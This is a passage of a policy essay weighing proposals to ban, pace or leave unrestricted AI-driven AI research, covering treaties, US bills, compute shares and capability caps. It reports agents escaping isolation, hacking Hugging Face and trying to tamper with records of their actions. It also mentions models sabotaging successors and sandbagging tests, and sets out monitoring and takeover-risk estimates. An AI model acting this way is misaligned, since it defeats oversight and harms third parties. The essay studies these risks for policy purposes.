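The ban has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment research has been solving its problems for several years and experts agree on which methods would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think meeting the conditions could take decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt it would be enough.

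### Why the draft does not stop at training

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They think it is unavoidable here because AI improves through both more computation and better algorithms, so if only one were restricted, progress would continue through the other.

They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and the draft requires no approval for runs that small. Regulators could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. The authors doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway.

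Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was a single idea that cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. Regulators could see a steady threefold gain making their thresholds too loose, but they might get no warning of a jump. A different approach to AI might also need far less computation from the start, in which case limits on large training runs would not cover it.

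The paper acknowledges several ways the agreement could fail. Countries might stay outside it, or members might run secret projects. Leaders who suspected a secret project would have to weigh the chance that it would succeed against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. The draft agreement lets existing chips stay in use, so a country that openly broke the rules could move quickly. Scher has called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. All of these problems get worse the longer governments wait, because chips spread and methods improve. The paper also concedes that neither the US nor the Chinese government yet has the will to sign.

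When they wrote the draft, they judged that existing models were not obviously good enough to advance AI research substantially, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. That judgment is now out of date. They also warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use it, which would require more invasive monitoring. People still supervise the research that Claude leads at Anthropic, so models may not have reached the point described in that warning, but an agreement signed now could not safely ignore what existing agents do.

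### Calls to limit self-improvement

Other proposals are less strict, or less specific about how to achieve their goals. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI. One would forbid AI systems to make copies of themselves or upgrade themselves unless people expressly agreed and took part. This would allow the loop to continue with human approval, so its effect would depend on how much of the work the people approving it checked.

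In October 2025 Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to a proposed American law, quotes their statement alongside an earlier open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Like the MIRI draft, the October statement puts the burden of proof on developers, but it would prohibit superintelligence itself without specifying which research would have to stop.

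In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for limits on the loop itself. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council that unchecked AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". He wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety before it was too late, according to Raja (2026), in *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief*. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) adds that he asked for independent verification in place of companies' own reports. A week later he published a document on AI governance. It urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research had made it safe, according to Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*.

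Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, endorsed that call on 28 September in his response to a joint statement by heads of state about controlling frontier AI. He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China, and warned them not to shield AI companies from liability in exchange for inspections. Türk and Brakel want action sooner than a treaty could bring it, but "limit" could mean anything from a modest cap to a complete stop.

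### Bills in Congress

A bill before the US Congress as of December 2026 would stop much of the loop, at least for a time. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the plan on 3 September, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

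The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and restrict systems that could help create it. The bill would also pause development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune one until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* calls the "corporate death penalty".

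A ban on superintelligence alone would let the loop run until it was close to producing superintelligence. Casar says the bill would also halt the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans" (Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*). The pause would do this for the largest models while it lasted, but its threshold is ten times the MIRI draft's. If smaller models are exempt, agents already on the market could keep improving them. If training efficiency tripled each year, a model trained with a tenth of the threshold computation would match today's models at the threshold in about two years. The head of the new department could adjust the threshold annually, which would narrow the gap.

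The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, though staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed it in a personal capacity. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves the bill's chances of a hearing. But both versions were still in committee, and unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could also veto a bill that passed, and The Standard notes that his administration has ruled out compulsory licensing of new models.

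Representative Ro Khanna's plan targets the loop more directly. His Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards existed (Stan, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, 2026). Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) describes the ban as temporary. Khanna announced the plan in late September but had apparently not introduced a bill by early December. By then he was also calling for a treaty with China that would include a global pause on recursive self-improvement, though EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that he saw no prospect of a comprehensive treaty while Trump was president.

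Two other measures stop short of a ban, though their names might suggest one. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Developers who met this requirement could still run the loop. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how far AI systems develop their successors, and would let evaluators ask companies for internal figures, including estimates of work done without human review. The Office of Representative Whitesides presents it as a step towards deliberately pacing automated research.

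Commentators have also drafted proposals that no legislator has to vote on, including the MIRI agreement and an outline that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 30 November. Amodei's outline would let self-improvement continue after a possible waiting period for each powerful new model. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Casar's reply that "laws are better" than blog posts.

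### What a ban would cost

Technology executives say that self-improving AI could bring advances in science and medicine, according to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). A ban would at least delay any such advances. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. They mainly answer that much of the benefit doesn't depend on the forbidden work. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using existing models, developers could still build specialised systems, and some larger training runs in fields such as medicine could be exempt.

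That answer is only partly convincing, because a general system that improved quickly might make discoveries that specialised tools would not. The strength of the objection depends on the size of the lost benefit relative to the danger. A 10% risk to all 8 billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could end all death and a ban removed the whole risk, after about 13 years the ban would have led to more deaths than it prevented. If AI could prevent only one death in ten, the break-even point would be more than 130 years away. If the risk were also only 1%, the break-even point would again be about 13 years. This calculation leaves out future generations, whose existence also depends on avoiding extinction, and every benefit of AI other than longer lives. But it shows why people who put the risk at 10% can accept a ban lasting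 decades that seems cruel to people who put the risk at a fraction of 1%.

A ban might also block the research needed to lift it. Safety researchers learn how capable models fail by working with them, and having agents do much of the research could be the fastest way to make the loop safe. The best evidence that agents could do this work is the Anthropic experiment in which they far outdid two human researchers on a safety problem.

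Scher and colleagues would keep some of this work legal. Researchers could still study existing models, and the technical body could authorise larger training runs for safety evaluations. They are sceptical about automating the rest. They argue that early agents may be too weak to solve the hardest alignment problems, and that agents strong enough to solve them would be more dangerous to rely on. The Anthropic experiment doesn't settle this, because its agents had a score to aim for. Lermen points to questions that have no score, such as what an AI system should do when the people instructing it disagree.

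The harder problem is how to end a ban this broad. Scher and colleagues want years of demonstrated success in alignment first, but researchers would have to build that record on models no more capable than the ban allows. Methods that worked on those models might fail on stronger ones. The globally monitored project could test the methods on stronger models, but only by building systems that the ban forbids everyone else to build. Governments would therefore have to let the project begin before they had full proof of safety. A ban on AI-built AI alone would make this easier, because people could still build and study stronger models themselves, but it would also leave open a slower route to the superintelligence that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

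## The case for pacing automated AI research under stated conditions

Supporters of pacing accept much of the case for a ban, but they don't want to stop at today's models. Pacing avoids the problem of how to end a ban, because developers could keep building stronger models in steps, with time after each step to find and fix faults. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up, although progress "will still seem fast". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him calling current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes right and wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to advance alignment.

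Fast AI progress is also dangerous because some defences cannot speed up with it. In cybersecurity, AI could help attackers and defenders about equally quickly. In biology, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Slower AI progress would give vaccine makers, legislators and safety testers more time.

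A short delay would lead to far fewer preventable deaths than a ban lasting decades. By the arithmetic used earlier for a ban, a two-year delay would lead to at most 120 million such deaths, even if AI could end all death. That is 1.5% of the 8 billion people alive, so the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AI could prevent only one death in ten, a cut of 0.15 points would be enough. Nobody has measured how much risk a year of delay removes, but the required reduction is small.

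If the feedback loop fades by itself, no company will reach the threshold, and a conditional limit will never slow any research. People who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible could therefore agree to the same rule as people who fear one.

### From a request for brakes to a call to slow down

In June, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development so that alignment research and institutions could keep up. Several well-funded developers in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. A company could pause alone immediately, but the main effect would be to let a rival take the lead. Anthropic also said a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it left all three open.

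On 28 July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories warned that AI capabilities might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

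The letter's backers did not ask for a pause or name a trigger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they disagree with each other, which may explain why the letter is so short. OpenAI backed it as a company. In a statement that thezvi quotes, OpenAI said that AI might at some point speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it.

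A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed a serious failure of control. It had set roughly 1,200 agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Chan and colleagues describe how the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for new capabilities. On 4 September the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws said in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way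 to prevent a catastrophe, and called on the companies to work together.

Amodei cited the same incident when he called for an actual slowdown that month. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving this way could build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Indian Express describes his plan in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He says this would not halt training, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and the outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He concedes that some of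 this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people choose to build AI. The commentator thezvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. In his view, Amodei has to believe that well-run companies showing moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology itself. Supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban disagree mainly over this assumption. Extra time between models is valuable if careful work on each one can make the next one safe, but pacing only postpones the disaster if nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe at any speed.

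Chan and colleagues' proposal is closer to the letter's. They want governments to prepare limits now and activate them as evidence of benefits and risks emerges. A developer might then have to meet requirements before continuing, such as monitoring its automated research reliably, consulting more widely or limiting how much capabilities rise in a given period. Governments could also work with data centres on ways to pause particular research workloads without shutting down the rest.

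### The Institute for Progress scheme

In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, complained that "pacing" was too vague to base policy on. It proposed defining the term as a three-step if-then rule.

The first step is to name the automated research activities that could cause severe harm. These might be research above a certain speed or research aimed at particular capabilities. IFP worries that attackers might gain new abilities before defenders can respond, or that models might improve faster than companies can monitor them. It also worries that a company might keep models so far ahead of everyone else's that it gains dangerous economic or political power.

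Officials would then set a threshold for each activity. IFP would give this work to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI, with advice from developers, chip companies and independent evaluators. CAISI's guidelines would define what level of risk from automated research is unacceptable, how closely people must oversee the agents, and how a company should divide its resources between capability research and safety.

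If a company crosses a threshold, the third step is to move compute and staff away from the risky activity. Some could go into spreading existing AI, by running current models for more customers or building specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The rest could go into safety, including alignment research and better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. The guidelines would also include a plan for moving the people and hardware while keeping the company commercially viable.

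Suppose the named activity is agents designing and running training experiments without human review. The threshold might be reached when agents run half of a company's experiments this way and its models are improving at twice their previous rate. A company that crossed it would stop adding compute to those experiments and move some of their existing compute to customers and safety teams. Once the safety teams had found a reliable way to monitor the agents, the company could return the compute to the experiments.

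Pacing suits companies better than a ban because they keep earning money from their hardware and can get the limit lifted by doing the safety work. IFP expects that paced research could still move much faster than today's. It wants to avoid daily leaps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos.

The scheme is weaker than it first appears, because in IFP's detailed recommendation crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources, and officials would still have to decide whether to act. IFP does not think automation justifies such a step yet, and it is not asking the government or the companies to commit to any particular guidelines. It sees most of the value in planning for what to do after capabilities take off. Moving compute to customers also strengthens the slower loop described earlier, in which companies spend revenue on more hardware.

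### Limits with numbers attached

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group known for the month-by-month scenario *AI 2027*, has published the most specific limits. Its newer *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes, among other policies, an international effort to pace frontier AI development. In that plan, countries coordinate before any of them seriously regulates its own companies. After the employees' letter, the group spent most of a week working out what the United States could do first by itself. *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options, with figures the group calls tentative.

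| Option | Limit on each company | How the limit would change |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute goes to outside customers | Ends when a longer-term limit is ready |
| Compute shares | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Shares change as the government measures capabilities |
| Older models only | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research | Each model becomes available as it ages |
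| Risk ceiling | For example, less than 1% existential risk a month | Ceiling moves with new evidence and with what China does |

The group would start with the simplest option and move to better ones as the government became able to run them, but would skip one of the two middle options. In its modelling, the compute shares take effect once AI can fully automate software engineering.

The compute shares would leave 5% for improving capabilities. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best production code out of the experiments, which would make the findings less relevant to the models they use.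 The group would therefore start the safety share at about 5% and raise it if the research proved useful.

A fixed share also loosens as hardware grows. If a company's compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the rate cited earlier for the world's stock of AI chips, then after about two and a half years 5% of it would equal all the compute the company has now. The government would have to keep raising the minimums to hold research steady.

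The nine-month rule would slow AI's improvement of AI research but not stop it, because every improvement would still reach the research agents eventually. The rule has more effect when progress is fast, since a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the newest one. The group thinks sceptics who expect slow progress might accept the rule for that reason, since it would hold research back very little if they are right. The public would probably also get new models before the companies' own researchers could use them, instead of the companies using them first in secret.

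The group would prefer the risk ceiling if governments could run it well. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe over a given period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could then earn permission to move faster by using safer methods, even inefficient ones, or by withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor. Flat limits on compute offer no such incentive, and most of the extra time they provide comes early, while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and models can help more with alignment.

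The 1% figure comes from a worked example. The group supposes that getting from automated software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, a 40% risk comes to roughly 1% per company per month. The group admits that this is an enormous risk, and notes that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

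A monthly ceiling on risk also allows more total risk the longer it delays the transition. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would create a total risk of about 42% over 18 months. If the ceiling stretched the transition to three years, the total would rise to about 66%. Keeping it at 40% would require a ceiling of about 0.5% a month. A limit on total risk would avoid this problem, although assessors would still have no proven way of telling 0.5% from 1%.

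### A cap on capability gains, worked through

None of those four options directly limits how much a model may improve. A rule that did might cap the gain of each developer's best internal model at four points a quarter on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That would allow 16 points a year, the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

Suppose a company starts the year with a model that scores 160, so its ceiling for the first quarter is 164. In February, a new model reaches 164 during training. The company has to pause training until April, when the ceiling is due to rise to 168. The size of that increase could depend on how well the company's monitors catch acts of sabotage planted by testers. If they had missed too many, the ceiling would stay at 164. If they had caught nearly all of them, it might rise to 170. An incident like the attack on Hugging Face would freeze the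 ceiling until investigators understood the cause.

The regulator would also have to decide what happens to unused points. Say a second company also starts at 160 but reaches only 161 by the end of March. If ceilings rise on a fixed timetable, it can gain seven points in the next quarter, the kind of jump the cap was meant to prevent. If each new ceiling starts from the company's latest score, it can go only to 165 and loses the three points it did not use. Every company would then have a reason to use its full allowance each quarter, even when it would prefer to go slower. A compromise would be to let companies carry over one or two points.

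For this to work, the regulator would have to test every strong model inside the company, including unfinished and unreleased ones, with the best available tools attached. The scores would also have to be precise. If each score is uncertain by two points either way, the difference between two scores is uncertain by nearly three, which is most of the quarter's allowance. Longer periods would help, because the same error is a smaller share of a yearly allowance of 16 points.

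Companies would have an incentive to make their models do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project suggests including private tests that developers cannot prepare for. It thinks auditors could usually expose a model that hides its ability if they trained it further on AI research tasks and had AI systems search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

A broad index could miss gains confined to AI research. To catch them, the regulator could also use other figures that IFP lists: how often people review the agents' work, how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, and how much of a company's progress comes from better algorithms, data or hardware. If those figures changed sharply while the index score barely moved, the regulator would have reason to look more closely. IFP wants companies to publish this information voluntarily, but a binding cap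 could hardly depend on voluntary reporting.

### Thresholds in company frameworks and in law

The idea of pausing at a danger threshold predates the current debate about research agents. *Coordinated Pausing*, written when GPT-4 was new, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause when they find them, and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

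Several developers now publish safety frameworks to comply with state laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The frameworks must cover models that a company uses only internally, so in principle they apply to research agents. But IFP found that neither law requires companies to disclose anything specific to automated research. Neither law would have obliged OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. IFP also found that developers and the government had not agreed on any guidelines for a surge in capabilities driven by automated research. A company that sets a threshold for its own agents therefore has no common standard to base it on.

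Two bills in Congress would add reporting duties. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to explain publicly how they weigh risk before using a new model internally. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026 comes closer to setting a threshold for AI that improves AI research. It would require developers to report any internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research, but they could keep using the model after reporting it.

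### What AI researchers think of red lines

Evidence about researchers' views comes mainly from the interviews behind Lermen's figure of 20 out of 25. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to take part in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes each and took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

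The sample was not random, and people who worry about the subject may have been more willing to talk. One researcher identified the themes alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants into categories, so nobody knows how much a second person would have agreed with the results. The reasons people gave are more useful than the percentages.

Participants in 17 interviews feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which is a reason to pace automated AI research. But they disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. Some feared that the more precisely officials defined a red line, the less it would match the actual danger. For instance, a benchmark score is easy to check, but a model could reach it without being able to run a research programme. "Autonomous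 self-improvement" describes the danger better but is much harder to measure. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without unjustifiable surveillance. One former frontier researcher called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", because a crude rule is at least transparent.

Field and colleagues conclude that almost all participants favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on research automation and more visibility into internal deployment. But only five clearly said they preferred it to rigid thresholds, so the interviews are weak evidence against limits themselves. Transparency would also supply the measurements that a conditional limit needs. Several of the critics objected mainly to setting a threshold years in advance, and one wanted rules that could adapt as capabilities changed, which is close to what supporters of pacing propose.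 The interviews took place almost a year before the Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter, so opinions may have changed since.

### Acting in time, and treating companies equally

One participant said that a red line could hold back useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late. A government also needs time to notice that a company has crossed the line and to respond, so the line has to be below the dangerous level by at least as much progress as the company can make in that time. If the response took three months and progress accelerated as in the earlier illustration with no limits, a margin that was generous at the start would soon be too small.

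The best answer is to settle the response in advance, so that crossing the threshold changes what a company may do without requiring a new political decision. This is why the step from "consideration" to an automatic limit matters so much in IFP's scheme. The AI Futures Project believes the US government could require companies to pace development today with almost no preparation. A reader of its post replied that no existing law allows this and that Congress would take too long to pass one. If the reader is right, legislators need to pass the conditions well before any company meets them, while the danger still looks hypothetical.

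Another risk, Chan and colleagues warn, is that badly designed rules could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. The US government has already singled out a developer. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. That order restricted access, not research, but officials could misuse a vague pacing law in much the same way.

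The AI Futures Project thinks its compute shares are safer in this respect because the same percentages apply to everyone. Its risk ceiling depends on judgement, so a hostile government could abuse it more easily, even if every company faced the same assessors. The option that targets danger most directly therefore requires the most trust in the government. Equal percentages are not perfectly neutral either. A company with millions of customers could easily use 70% of its compute to serve them, while a young company with few customers might have to leave much of its hardware idle.

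## The case that special limits are unnecessary or harmful

Some critics doubt the assumption, shared by supporters of a ban and supporters of pacing, that the loop could get out of control unless someone restrains it. They expect AI research to stay difficult enough to keep the loop under control. Others accept that the loop might accelerate, but expect limits to make matters worse or would rather restrict what AI systems are allowed to do and know than how capable they become.

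### Frictions inside AI research

AI can keep accelerating AI research only if there are good ideas, hardware to test them, data to learn from and time to train the resulting models. If agents make one of these abundant, the others are likely to hold research back. The argument that these constraints would slow research without special limits depends on their combined effect, so it can hold even if no single constraint is decisive.

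Diminishing returns are the most familiar friction, and the formula for r already includes them. They may affect agents especially quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that many people have noticed agents improve an algorithm rapidly and then run out of improvements. But a stronger agent may find improvements that its predecessor missed, so if one model stalls, that doesn't show that the whole loop would stall.

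Some knowledge can only come from the physical world. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) gives the example of Archimedes, who was probably as brilliant as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity because he lacked two thousand years of observations, instruments and mathematics. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A superintelligent system would also have to wait for this kind of experiment.

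This is a good reason to doubt that AI could transform medicine in a week. It is a weaker reason to doubt the research feedback loop, because most AI research happens on computers, where an agent can test a change quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think agents may accelerate in easily checked work, such as software and mathematics, well before they do in messier fields. This uneven acceleration would still produce better AI researchers.

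Tasks that agents cannot do may also slow research, however fast agents do everything else. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could cause an explosion despite such tasks. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow progress.

Training runs take time too, often three months or more. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could keep improving a model after its main training run, or find ways to shorten that run. A model that needs half the computation takes about half as long to train on the same hardware. Nobody knows how much either approach could help.

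### Whether researchers can replace compute

Of the obstacles that could slow AI research, limited compute has the most direct evidence. If a company had a million capable agents but no additional chips, the agents might design better experiments and so need fewer of them, or they might spend most of their time waiting for hardware.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how research compute per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek as wages rose relative to the price of compute. Their data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year.

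The elasticity of substitution measures how much companies shift from one input to another when relative prices change. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using over 10% more compute per employee, the elasticity is above 1 and economists call labor and compute substitutes, meaning that one can largely do the other's work. If compute per employee rises by less than 10%, the elasticity is below 1 and the two are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

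When Whitfill and Wu counted all research compute alike, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor of 2.58. On that estimate, agents could replace much of the compute, and software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware if the returns to research were high enough.

They then measured compute by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest training run. Computing has become cheaper, but the largest runs have grown so much that each of these experiments costs more. This time they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion could then happen only if software became so much easier to improve as it got better that a fixed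 human staff could cause one unaided. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct records of research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later figure that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the results if the true ratio was constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second of the two estimates could be badly wrong if it changed over the decade.

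The first estimate is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the estimate crossed 1, the line between substitutes and complements. With so little data, 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell which applies. At exactly 1, the outcome depends on the weight of compute in research, and the weight of two-thirds used earlier makes the loop fade at central estimates of r.

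Chan and colleagues agree that an explosion through software alone looks impossible if experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, but they say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow that fast. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can learn from experiments a thousandth of the full size can run a thousand times as many, but that gain happens only once. To remove the bottleneck permanently, agents would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

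Better algorithms may also need more hardware to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods have improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5 for small ones. In an extreme version of their model, a better algorithm helps only a company with enough training compute to use it, so capabilities eventually stop rising if hardware is fixed, however good the agents are. But researchers may have favoured methods that suit large models because they expected their hardware to keep growing. Agents with a fixed supply of chips could look for different methods.

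The supply of chips may grow more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If compute is the bottleneck, this opposition could limit how much AI improves AI research, even without a law about such research.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Critics' best quantitative support is Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop in which AI improves AI research is not yet self-sustaining. They set the threshold for a self-sustaining loop at a 15% rise in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's index, which they derived by tracing the effect of a small improvement around the loop.

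Suppose a company makes its training software 1% more efficient. Judging by past data, this adds about 0.065 points to its next model's score. If each point makes research 15% more productive, the new model raises total research effort by about 1%. Efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually makes software 1% more efficient. The first improvement would therefore lead to another of the same size.

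At their estimate of 9% a point, the same improvement leads to further gains of only about 0.6%, then 0.3%, and so on, for a total of a little over 2%. The loop therefore more than doubles the value of the original work, but it cannot continue without more people or hardware.

The 9% assumes that a fourfold gain in staff productivity was spread evenly over 16 points. A smaller gain would lower the figure, and a gain concentrated in recent models would raise it:

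| Gain in staff productivity | If spread over all 16 points | If it all came in the last 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4% a point | 9% a point |
| Fourfold | 9% a point | 17% a point |

Only the fourfold gain concentrated in the last eight points passes the 15% threshold, and even that may overstate the effect, because staff are only one input to research. But the threshold is also uncertain, because the threefold annual gain in efficiency covers only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate of a tenfold annual gain for the whole development process. Using that estimate in the same calculation lowers the threshold to about 7%, so even their 9% would pass it.

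The estimate therefore gives some support to the view that the loop has not taken off, but does not rule out that it has. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have probably not reached the threshold, but emphasise that newer systems are bringing them closer. Forecasters were divided even before the latest models were released. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines hardware with software efficiency, would triple by 2029, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%.

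Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the figures that could settle the matter, especially how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running agents. They also suggest giving research teams randomly assigned amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the hardware. Such measurement is the natural alternative to limits for critics who expect frictions to slow AI progress. But Chan and colleagues warn that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so officials who waited for clear evidence before preparing a response might not have time to act.

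### Agents with open-ended research questions

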